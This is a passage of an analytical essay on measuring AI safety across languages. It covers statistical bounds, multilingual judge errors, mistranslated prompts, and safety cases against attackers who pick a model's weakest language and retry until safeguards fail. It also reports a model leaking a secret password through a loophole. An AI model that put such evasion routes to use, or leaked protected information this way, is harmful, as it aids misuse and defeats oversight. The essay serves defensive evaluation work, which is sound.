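Testing ten languages gives ten chances for a bound to be wrong. To be 95% confident that all ten hold, the tester can allow each one an error chance of 0.5% instead of 5%. If a language has no failures in 200 prompts, this raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 1.5% to about 2.6%.

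Resampling can provide a similar allowance when the rates are not zero. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compares several languages with English and records the largest deviation in any language, in standard errors, for each resample. The 95th percentile of these deviations sets the width of every interval. The paper's intervals extended 2.8 to 3.5 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for a single language.

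The tester doesn't need the wider bounds to claim only that the *worst* language's failure rate is below a certain level. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) explains the principle for clinical trials: calculate an ordinary bound for each analysis and report the least favourable. If some language really had a rate above 1.5%, it would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance of seeing none in all ten languages would also be below 5%. If all ten show none, the tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the worst rate is below 1.5%. If one language instead had 3 failures in 200 and the other nine had none, the bound on the worst rate would be 3.8%. The tester would still need the 2.6% bounds to make separate claims about the other nine.

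Average failure rates are much easier to bound. If there are no failures in all 2,000 prompts, the upper bound on the mean failure rate across languages is 0.15%, a tenth of the bound for the worst language.

Requiring every language to pass has a cost, which *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes for product experiments. The individual tests need no stricter significance level, but each needs more data if a good product is to pass them all. A model with a true rate of 0.2% in every language has a 67% chance of no failures in 200 prompts, but less than a 2% chance of none in all ten languages. A safety case that required perfect scores would reject nearly every model of this quality. (All these bounds also assume that judges and translators make no mistakes.)

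### How much noise does each summary carry?

The table shows the results a tester would get by testing the three invented models many times, with 200 new prompts in each language each time. Each cell gives the true score, the average measured score and the standard deviation between tests, in that order. The scores are unsafe-response rates in percent, and all figures are approximate.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model C |
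|---|---|---|---|
| Per-language mean | 3.0 → 3.0 (± 0.4) | 3.5 → 3.5 (± 0.4) | 2.8 → 2.8 (± 0.4) |
| Atkinson-style power mean, $p = 2$ | 6.7 → 6.7 (± 0.9) | 3.5 → 3.7 (± 0.4) | 3.9 → 4.1 (± 0.6) |
| Average of the worst three | 7.7 → 8.3 (± 1.0) | 3.5 → 4.9 (± 0.6) | 7.0 → 7.0 (± 1.0) |
| Worst language | 21.0 → 21.0 (± 2.9) | 3.5 → 5.6 (± 0.9) | 7.0 → 8.5 (± 1.4) |

The mean has no bias, and it has the least noise because errors in different languages partly cancel. Atkinson's original score at ε = 1, calculated from safe-response rates, is almost as steady, but only because it nearly equals the mean for these models. The worst-language rate is the noisiest for every model and the most biased for B and C.

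A noisy summary can still rank two models reliably if their true scores are far enough apart. In this example, the measured mean would put C ahead of B about 90% of the time, while the worst-three average and the worst-language rate would put B ahead about 95% of the time. Each of these rankings matches the one given by that summary's true scores. The power mean would correctly put B ahead only about two thirds of the time, because its true scores for B and C differ by just 0.4 points. Reaching 95% would take about 1,500 prompts per language. Noise is therefore a poor reason to choose the mean over the worst-language rate, but it does make it important to check how large a difference the test can detect.

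Tail averages become more attractive as the number of groups grows. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, studied tests for whether any group's results differ from the average. The total number of samples needed to test the largest difference grows in proportion to the number of groups, while for a tail average it grows at most with the square root of that number. The reduction in samples matters little for ten languages, but could be large for hundreds of combinations of language, dialect and age group. However, a tail average can miss a single badly served group. If one language in 100 is 50 points worse than average and the other 99 are about average, the difference averaged over the worst ten is only about 5 points.

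A tester can avoid the upward bias in the worst language's rate by using one set of prompts to identify the language that seems worst and a fresh set to measure its rate. For model B, the second measurement would average 3.5% instead of 5.6%. For model A, the first set would almost always pick out language 10, and the second would confirm a rate of about 21%. This check needs extra prompts in only one language, far fewer than enlarging the whole test would take.

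## Does the same score mean the same thing in two languages?

Retesting the worst-scoring language with fresh prompts guards against bad luck, but not against an error that recurs in every test. If the judge is stricter in Thai than in French, Thai may score worst each time even though the model behaves equally well in both.

### What each summary has to compare

Economists face the same problem with well-being, which has no common scale across people. d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that the utilitarian sum requires gains in well-being to be comparable between people, while leximin requires levels of well-being to be comparable.

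A judge's mistakes can upset both kinds of comparison between languages. Let $s$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches in a language, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly labels harmful. If the true rate is $r$, the measured rate is on average

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r) = f + (s-f)\,r.$$

Suppose a grader flags a share $s$ of harmful answers and a share $f$ of harmless ones. A model that never answers harmfully still gets a measured rate of $f$, and each extra point on its true rate adds $s-f$ points to the measured one. Ranking models by their mean across languages still gives the right order if $f$ differs between languages, as long as $s-f$ does not. Ranking them by their worst language requires both $f$ and $s-f$ to be the same in every language. A floor compares each measured rate with a fixed number such as 5%, so a model can land on the wrong side even when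 the grader's errors are identical in every language.

Missed failures can make the mean rank models in the wrong order. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers in language 10 of the three-model example and makes no other mistakes, model A's measured rate there falls from 21% to 10.5%, and its mean falls from 3.0% to 1.95%. Model C's mean falls from 2.8% to 2.45%, so A wrongly appears safer on average than C.

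If $s$ and $f$ both vary between languages in unknown ways, hardly any rule for ranking models is left. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains that Kenneth Arrow proved his impossibility theorem for the case where nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's. Sen showed that it still holds when each person's own gains are measurable. The only rules that meet Arrow's other conditions let one person decide, which here would mean ranking models by a single language. A tester can still call one model safer than another if it does better in every language, as three of the Claude models in Anthropic's February card did against the other two.

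### Requests that change in translation

Some of the distortion comes from errors in translating the prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests with translations into nine languages. Native speakers rated all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car without setting off the alarm had become a question about warming the car up. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about secretly drinking it.

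Errors like these can raise or lower a rate. A garbled request may be too vague to get a harmful answer, or so harmless that models answer it freely and the judge counts the answers as failures. Only 43% of the responses to the Bengali car question counted as safe.

One way to limit the problem is to test only languages with good translation software. Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, had three systems translate about 15,000 English prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They kept the version with the best automatic quality score and dropped a prompt if every version scored too low. They also chose languages in which automated judges were good. Large differences remained, with Llama 3 8B giving safe responses to 98.8% of the prompts about tax crime in French and 67.7% in Italian. Limiting the languages makes the comparison cleaner, but it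 leaves out the low-resource languages that cause the most concern.

Even a perfectly translated prompt may not suit the place where it is used. In the joint government test that Vij and colleagues describe, the Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law. One prompt about copyright infringement concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the request was no longer harmful.

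*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of local context in seven African languages. It used two versions of 100 harmful English prompts, a faithful translation and an adaptation with African places and institutions. GPT-5.2's average unsafe-response rate in the African languages was 2.9% on the faithful versions and 11.4% on the adapted ones. The rate also rose in English, from 1% to 7%, so the adapted prompts were harder in any language, and this accounts for much of the increase. Adapted prompts are closer to what local users might ask, but they make languages harder to compare than faithful translations do.

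### Judges that are stricter in some languages

The joint test, which included more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, is one of the best sources on automated judges' errors because human annotators checked the judge in all ten languages. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, they disagreed on no more than 5%. Japanese has far more text online than Swahili, so a shortage of training data cannot be the only cause of the disagreement.

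These errors are large compared with the differences the test was measuring. Both models' acceptability rates in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of their English rates. The judge's errors in Japanese could move the rate by anything from zero, if they cancelled out, to 18.9 points, if they all went the same way. The institutes avoided this problem by using the human labels, but a developer that relies on an automated judge would still face it.

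The judge's errors leaned towards leniency. The most common disagreement was over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted. In one French test, a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The judge ruled that the model had kept the secret. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start of a response, although Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. It was also inconsistent between languages, accepting an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who used illegal ammunition but rejecting a Farsi version whose hero had an Afghan name.

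*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) isolates the judge's effect on scores by using content with the same meaning in 23 languages. Automated judges gave higher scores to content in lower-resource languages. They picked the better of two responses more than 90% of the time, but acceptance rates differed by up to 43% between languages when all had the same pass mark. So a judge can rank responses well even if its scores are not comparable across languages. If judges are too generous in low-resource languages, a worst-language score will understate the problem or identify the wrong language.

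Researchers often check automated judges only in English or only on average. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an Arabic evaluation that relied on a check from an English test and compared none of its judge's Arabic labels with human ones. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had bilingual people check 5% of GPT-4o's labels in their South Asian test. Agreement was about 0.64 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this is one figure for all 12 languages and could hide a language where the judge did badly. The Frontier Model Forum advises validating judges separately in each language. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that reliability also varies by subject, with judges more reliable on violence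 than on financial advice.

With enough human labels in each language, a tester can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve the earlier formula for the true rate, $r = (m-f)/(s-f)$. Suppose the measured rate is 6% in two languages and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in both. If it catches 80% of harmful answers in the first language and 50% in the second, the true rates are 5.1% and 8.3%. This correction assumes the judge makes the same errors with every model, which is doubtful. In Igbo, Akinode and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with native speakers on 72% of GPT-5.2's responses but only 45% of GPT-4o's.

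### Safe because it did not understand

A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a useless answer, and a test with only two labels will usually count that answer as safe. In the joint test, one French prompt contained a coded question about the first crewed moon landing, which the model had been told not to discuss. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country and got an "acceptable" label. In Cantonese, one of the two models answered half the prompts entirely in English, so its Cantonese score partly measured its English answers.

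Akinode and colleagues therefore use three labels. *Jailbroken* responses do what the harmful request asked, *refused* responses explicitly decline, and *deflected* responses do neither, usually because they are off-topic or confused. For six languages, three native speakers labelled responses from five models to the same 50 prompts. The table shows the majority labels and, in the last column, how often GPT-4.1, the automated judge, agreed with them.

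| Language | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected | Jailbroken, as a share of responses not deflected | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29% | 62% | 9% | 32% | 80% |
| Hausa | 48% | 43% | 10% | 53% | 70% |
| Chichewa | 42% | 36% | 22% | 53% | 66% |
| Yoruba | 34% | 27% | 39% | 56% | 61% |
| Igbo | 22% | 27% | 51% | 45% | 58% |
| Amharic | 22% | 15% | 63% | 59% | 57% |

Hausa has the highest unsafe-response rate, and Amharic and Igbo have the lowest. But models refused less often in Amharic than in any other language, and if we leave out the deflected responses, Amharic becomes the worst. A maximin score would therefore depend on how the tester treated deflection. With only 50 prompts, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

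The same pattern appears in the automated labels for 16 models. The average unsafe-response rate was 16% in English and about 17% in the African languages, but refusals fell from 78% to about 63% and deflections rose from 6% to about 20%. A report that gave only the unsafe-response rate would miss almost all of this change.

A model may deflect a request because it doesn't understand it or because it is avoiding an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of harmful requests in English, which it understands well, so some of those responses were probably polite evasions. Harmless requests are a better test of comprehension because a model has little reason to evade them. DeepSeek 3.2 deflected 11% of the harmless requests in English and 47% in Amharic.

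A model's poor comprehension of a language can limit harmful answers, but that protection can weaken in newer versions. On a set of Amharic prompts based on local situations, Grok 3 deflected about 50% and the newer Grok 4.3 about 27%, but the unsafe-response rate rose from 13% to 18%. Better comprehension seems to have turned some useless answers into harmful ones.

### A model that separates the causes

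Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. They tested 16 language models from five developers, most at four settings for how random the answers are, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every MultiJail prompt ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged the responses.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty. Here the configurations are the pupils, and a safe response is a correct answer. For configuration $j$, prompt $i$ and language $L$, the chance of a safe response is

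$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big).$$

- $\theta_j$ is the configuration's general safety, and $\delta_{jL}$ is its particular strength or weakness in language $L$.
- $\beta_i$ is the hardness of the prompt in English, and $\gamma_L$ is the added difficulty of the language for all prompts.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is the remaining effect of this prompt in this language, for example because of a mistranslation.
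- $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose $\alpha_i$ is 1, $\delta_{jL}$ is 0, and the configuration's safety exceeds the prompt's hardness by 3. The chance of an unsafe response is then 4.7% in English and 7.6% in a language with $\gamma_L = 0.5$. If the prompt also has $\tau_{iL} = 2$ in that language, the chance rises to 38%.

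Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Since many of these are the same model at different settings, a fairer count is 6 of the 16 models. Across all Grok configurations, the unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only looked safer in other languages because it did not understand the requests. A second language model searched Grok's responses for signs of incomprehension and found them in 2.2% of the Javanese, Swahili and Bengali responses. Removing these raised the Javanese rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the English rate. The audit defined incomprehension much more narrowly than "deflected", since it counted any response that engaged with the content as understanding. But Akinode and colleagues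 found a similar pattern in Grok 4. Its unsafe-response rate was 23% in English and 9% in the African languages, and it also refused more often in the African languages (79% compared with 72%). The result for English also held on a second set of prompts, XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations failed most in English, though nobody has yet explained why.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$ (the square of a correlation of about −0.10). This does not make translation harmless, because bad translations were rare but over-represented among the extreme cases. The hot-wiring question alone accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of $\tau$. The 1% also covers only effects specific to a prompt, so if a translator made every request in a language slightly milder, most of the effect would show up elsewhere in the equation. Cultural mismatch may matter too. Native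 speakers saw signs of it in 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of $\tau$, such as a Bengali request for someone's US Social Security number.

The checks on the judge, GPT-5.2, suggest that it was reliable overall but provide little evidence for individual languages. Two people labelled 300 responses as safe or unsafe and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them. Average kappa ranged from 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese to 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili. But each language had only 30 responses, and only the Bengali, Chinese and Thai checks involved native speakers. The checkers used Google Translate for the other languages, so perfect agreement in Swahili is weak evidence that the judge was reliable in that language. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge instead raised GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate from 6.6% to 9.7%, but did not change the order of the three configurations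 compared.

### Should adjusted scores replace the raw rates?

The equation solves the comparability problem partly by assumption. If every configuration does worse in Javanese, we cannot tell from the data whether Javanese is difficult ($\gamma$) or every configuration has a weakness there ($\delta$), because only the difference between these terms affects the result. A judge that is stricter in Javanese on every prompt would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues set all the language terms to zero in English, added assumptions that keep most values of $\tau$ small, and chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed about equally hard in every language. The model also assumes that a single dimension of safety covers all kinds of harm, which fitted MultiJail well but XSafety only marginally.

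They tested their method of choosing anchors on simulated data. It worked well when equal numbers of prompts were harder and easier outside English. When half the prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were faulty, which is worse than picking at random. A general weakness in safety training outside English could produce this one-sided pattern. In a simulation based on their estimates, which are less one-sided, 27% of the anchors were faulty when half the prompts had a language effect.

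When Zhang and colleagues ranked configurations by $\theta$ instead of by the raw rate over all languages, 43% of them moved at least ten places. Because the language terms are zero in English, $\theta$ describes how safe a configuration is in English. Adding $\delta$ gives a score for another language, but still leaves out $\gamma$, the difficulty that all configurations share there. In the worked example, the configuration's adjusted safety is the same in both languages, but its unsafe-response rate is 4.7% in the first and 7.6% in the second.

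Adjusted scores should therefore not replace raw rates in a safety report. Mistranslated prompts and judging errors are faults in the test, and the tester should correct them before publishing a rate. But if a model is less safe in Javanese because Javanese is hard for it, Javanese speakers still get the less safe model, and adjusting for that difficulty would hide the failure. The estimates are better suited to diagnosis, because large values of $\tau$ can help testers find translations to check and help developers find requests that need more safety training in a particular language.

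## What should a safety case claim when an attacker can choose the language?

A model's weakness in Javanese puts Javanese speakers at risk, but anyone can exploit it by translating a request into Javanese, including someone who wants help with a weapon. A developer who argues that a model is safe to release therefore has to consider the languages an attacker might choose as well as the ones its customers use.

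### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and carmakers and healthcare organisations have since adopted it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. If the objective is that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, test results in 40 languages are evidence, and the list of languages is part of the scope. The case also needs an argument for why those results are relevant to an attacker who may use a different language.

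Developers can easily leave out the argument that links a claim to its evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example in which the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A safety case has the same gap if it claims that a model is safe in every supported language and then gives only one average.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through a full case for an imaginary assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The main claim is that the assistant keeps the added risk below a threshold. Smaller claims support it, including these three:

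- The test requests represent what a person pursuing that harm would ask.
- The testers are more competent than the novices, and at least as well equipped.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released product.

None of the three claims in their outline mentions languages, but all of them depend on languages. The requests should cover what an attacker would want to know, rather than copy the mix of languages in past traffic. Testers who work only in English are worse equipped than a novice with translation software. A filter's results in English may overstate how well it works in Tamil.

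### Why the weakest language sets the level of protection

If a model refuses a request in nine languages but answers it in a tenth, the attacker still gets the answer. Against an attacker who can use any of the ten languages and knows which is weakest, the model is only as safe as it is in that language.

A follower of Harsanyi, who counts every harmful answer equally, can accept this argument for the worst-language rate, because it does not depend on Rawls or on any view about fairness. Such a person would average the rates across languages, weighting each language by its share of harmful requests. But attackers can switch to the language with the highest rate. If they all do, that language has all the weight and the weighted mean equals the worst-language rate. Attackers who do this are a real version of the hypothetical opponent in the minimax argument for maximin, who picks the worst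 possible weights.

If every attacker uses the weakest language, maximin also avoids the objection that it would accept 306 extra harmful answers in nine languages to prevent one in the tenth. Nobody would send the requests that produce those 306 answers.

Clymer and colleagues measure protection by time instead of by a success rate. Their testers record how long it takes to get round the safeguards and have a given number of harmful requests answered. To extend this to several languages, let $E_i(k)$ be the time needed for $k$ requests in language $i$, and $c_i(k)$ the extra time for translation. An attacker who knows these times needs only

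$$E(k) = \min_i\,\big[E_i(k) + c_i(k)\big].$$

Suppose that getting 50 requests past the safeguards takes 400 hours in each of nine languages and 20 hours in a tenth. The average is 362 hours, but an attacker who chooses the tenth language needs only 25, including five for translation. Clymer and colleagues compare the time required with how long novices would be willing to spend. If most novices would give up after 100 hours, the average suggests that the safeguards deter nearly everyone, even though most could get past them in the tenth language.

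### What the attacker knows and how often they can try

Some attackers don't know which language is weakest. If an attacker makes $a_i$ attempts in language $i$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-r_1)^{a_1}(1-r_2)^{a_2}\cdots(1-r_L)^{a_L}.$$

The table applies this formula to the three invented models. When the attacker picks a language at random, the figure is the average over the ten possible choices.

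| What the attacker does | Model A | Model B | Model C | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt in a random language | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% | C |
| One attempt in each language | 27.8% | 30.0% | 25.0% | C |
| Ten attempts in one random language | 17.7% | 30.0% | 22.2% | A |
| Ten attempts in the weakest language | 90.5% | 30.0% | 51.6% | B |

The order in the first row follows the mean. In the second row, the chance that every attempt fails is the product of the ten safe-response rates, so the order follows their geometric mean, which is Atkinson's score at ε = 1. The order in the last row follows maximin.

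The third row describes a persistent attacker who sticks to one language, perhaps because it is the only one they speak. Model A is safest against this attacker because it resists attacks well in nine of its ten languages. Its failures are concentrated in the remaining language, where at least one of ten attempts would probably succeed even if the failure rate were much lower.

A developer will face a mixture of these attackers. Suppose that some know which language is weakest and make ten attempts in it, while the rest make one attempt in each language. B becomes the safest model once about 19% of attackers know the weakest language. This knowledge stops mattering when attackers can easily make many attempts. With ten attempts in every language, their chance of success is between 94% and 98% for all three models.

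A safety case should assume that the attacker knows which language the safeguards are weakest in. Attackers can find it by trial and error or read about it in published tests. Clymer and colleagues follow the same principle when they require testers to have at least as much information about the system and its safeguards as novices would.

Ten attempts is also a low number. A May 2025 Anthropic report describes a standard that requires its safeguards to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of the cyber tests in Anthropic's September card gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the model. If each call had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 400 calls would be 98%.

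Small failure rates therefore offer little protection unless something limits the number of attempts. To keep the chance that an attacker succeeds within $k$ attempts below 5%, the failure rate in the weakest language must be below about $0.05/k$. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about $58k$ failure-free prompts in each language, which is 580 for ten attempts and 5,800 for a hundred.

Real attempts are not independent, so the figures can be too high or too low. If model A's rate of 21% means that it always answers 21 of every 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 79, repeating one request ten times leaves the chance of success at 21%, not 90.5%. But an attacker may also learn from failures, and may learn from a single success how to get other requests answered. Clymer and colleagues also treat separate misuse attempts as independent, though by an attempt they mean a whole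 project lasting more than two weeks. They concede that some of their assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them conservative.

### Does a harmful answer help as much in every language?

The unsafe-response rate measures how often the model complies, not how useful its answers are. A model that is weak in a language may give worse instructions in it. Clymer and colleagues account for this by grading answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

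If B's answers are equally useful in every language, A's 21% rate in language 10 is less dangerous than B's 3.5% only if A's answers in that language are less than a sixth as useful as B's. For single facts, Sonnet 4.6's knowledge-test scores in English (92.9%) and Igbo (76.7%) are far too close for that. But if a task had ten steps, and the model were as likely to get each step right as an answer on that test, it would get the whole task right 48% of the time in English and 7% in Igbo. Its Igbo instructions would then be about a seventh as useful as its English ones.

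This calculation is crude, because multiple-choice questions are not steps in a laboratory procedure, but it does show that a model's poor knowledge of a language could provide real protection against complex harms. Grok's results in Amharic suggested that this protection can weaken in newer models, which would invalidate a safety case that relied on it. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief adds that some technical knowledge is available mainly in languages other than English. Tests in English alone may therefore understate how much a model can help an attacker.

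An attacker who doesn't speak the language also has to translate the answer back, and a mistranslated quantity or instruction could make it useless. The errors that Ning and colleagues found in machine-translated Bengali and Malay prompts suggest that this is a real obstacle, at least with ordinary translation software, but native speakers don't face it. A developer who wants to rely on translation errors as a safeguard should have experts grade the answers after translation.

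Filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers, can change the result much more. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first such filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

If a filter stopped 95% of harmful answers in every language, model B's rate would fall from 3.5% to 0.175% everywhere. If it stopped only 20% in one language, the rate there would be 2.8%, 16 times as high as in the other nine. A filter can therefore make a product less safe in some languages than in others, even when the underlying model is equally safe in all of them. This worry is realistic, because the filter WildGuard worked fairly well on Singlish and hardly at all on Tamil.

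Account monitoring limits the number of attempts. If a developer suspended accounts after three attempts, an attacker who knew the weakest language would succeed 51% of the time against A, 10% against B and 20% against C. Clymer and colleagues test this safeguard separately, by estimating how much time an attacker loses to each ban. But monitoring works only if the software flags the requests as suspicious. The model's refusals, the filter and the monitoring may all be weak in a language with little training data. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then understate the risk.

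A filter also has to be running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap of about eleven months in its use of bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious finding in the company's risk report. A safety case that depends on a filter should therefore include evidence that the filter covers every route to the model as well as every language.

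### What guidance and risk reports say about languages

The Frontier Model Forum's brief, which covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks, addresses this problem most directly. It notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks include only 10 to 20 languages. Since no developer can fully test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages, the brief proposes three tiers: full coverage for high-priority languages, basic coverage for more languages, and a safety floor for low-resource ones. The criteria for high priority include number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, and variety of scripts and language families.

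On their own, these tiers would concentrate testing on the languages where it is least needed, because safety is often weakest where data is scarce. The brief partly avoids this by recommending that adversarial tests, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, cover more languages. It relies on the weakest-language argument that attackers can exploit any language, even one that few customers use. The brief does not say how low the unsafe-response rate must be to meet the floor.

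The brief also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that developers can tell whether the model or a filter has failed. For weapons and cyberattacks, it recommends measuring "uplift", meaning how much the model adds to what a person could do without it, instead of only counting refusals. That requires a separate baseline for each language, because a web search may turn up more in one language than another. The tests also need people who are fluent in the language and expert in the danger, and such people are scarce.

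European rules address this question indirectly. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it agree to assess large-scale risks, including those from weapons and cyberattacks, before release. The code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

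The chapter doesn't say which languages to test, but several of its requirements are relevant. Testers must be as good as likely attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities, and must test safeguards under adversarial pressure. Developers must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or attackers get round the safeguards. Because translation software is widely available, testing only in English would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. But a regulator who wanted to insist on more languages would have to base the argument on the chapter's general wording.

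Signatories must give the EU's AI Office all test results relevant to understanding these risks, which could include rates for each language. But they may publish only a summary, so the regulator might see a weakness that outside readers cannot.

Some company reports already resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a threat and then makes numbered claims about how the models behave. But the seven-language averages in the company's September card are hard to use in a safety case, partly because those tests left out some production safeguards. The cyber robustness tests include the safeguards, but the languages used are not listed. One outside team sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on any request. This is useful evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show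 whether they work equally well in Hindi or Yoruba.

### A claim that a multilingual test can support

A developer could base a safety case on a claim like this one, in which all the numbers are invented:

> With production filters on, the worst of the 40 listed languages has an unsafe-response rate below 0.5% on our biological-weapons test, with 95% confidence. Account controls stop each user after ten attempts. In unlisted languages, the product blocks questions about biological weapons.

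The first sentence needs a test large enough to allow a few failures. For example, the developer could send 2,000 independent prompts in each language and allow at most four harmful answers per language. Four failures in 2,000 give an upper bound of about 0.46% on the true rate. If all 40 languages pass, the claim about the worst one holds with 95% confidence, provided the judge's labels are correct. A model with a true rate of 0.05% in every language would pass the test in all 40 about 86% of the time.

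An attacker's chance of success depends on both this rate and the limit on attempts. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% in ten independent attempts and 39% in a hundred. The developer therefore needs evidence that account controls work in all 40 languages and that opening new accounts is difficult. To connect the result to harm, experts would also have to judge how much a successful answer helps an attacker.

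For the other languages, the developer's simplest option is to block the subject outright, but this denies biology students harmless answers and depends on software that recognises both the language and the subject. The developer could instead argue that the model understands the untested languages too poorly to be useful to an attacker. To support this, the developer would have to test each new model's technical knowledge in those languages.

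A third option is to generalise from a sample. If 59 randomly chosen languages all have true rates below the ceiling, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the languages in question exceed it. But 5% of 200 languages is ten, and an attacker needs only one. Random sampling is therefore better at describing a typical language than at ruling out a weak one, so the developer should also test the languages where it expects the worst results, along with dialects and alternative scripts.

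A safety case can also draw on evidence about how the developer built the model. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests just before release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they survived tests. Similarly, records of which languages the safety training and filters covered would give a better reason to expect safety in an untested language than good test scores in French and Korean.

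The safety case should also state when it stops applying. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, developers should report the foreseeable conditions in which their justification would fail. For claims about languages, these conditions include a new model version, a change to the filters, or a successful attack in a language that was supposed to be blocked. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep looking for weaknesses after release, and that the developer be required to correct a dangerous deployment within a month.

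By contrast, 600 prompts without a failure, 15 in each language, would be enough to support a claim that the *average* unsafe-response rate over the same 40 languages is below 0.5%. But a language with a true rate of 10% would show no failures in 15 prompts about a fifth of the time.

An average harmful-answer rate of 0.5% over 40 languages could mean a rate of 20% in one language and zero in the others, so testing more prompts would not fix a claim based on the average. An attacker who made ten independent attempts in that one language would have an 89% chance of at least one success. The average would have to be below 0.0125% to guarantee a rate below 0.5% in every language. A claim about the average is adequate only for a different objective, such as limiting the total number of harmful answers when people each ask once in their usual language.

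## What release rule protects ordinary users in every language?

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon can pick whichever language works, but someone who is thinking about suicide or has a violent partner will usually write in the language they know best. A bad answer harms that person first, and a low failure rate in French does not help them if they write in Swahili. The spread of failures across languages therefore matters for these users even if no attacker exploits it.

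Models also handle self-harm badly. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested models on several kinds of mental-health crisis and found that every model gave the most harmful or inappropriate answers to messages about self-harm, followed by suicidal thoughts. The tests did not compare languages. The paper warns that an answer may also be dangerous because it fails to calm the person or direct them to professional care. A flat refusal can therefore be a failure, although most safety tests would count it as safe.

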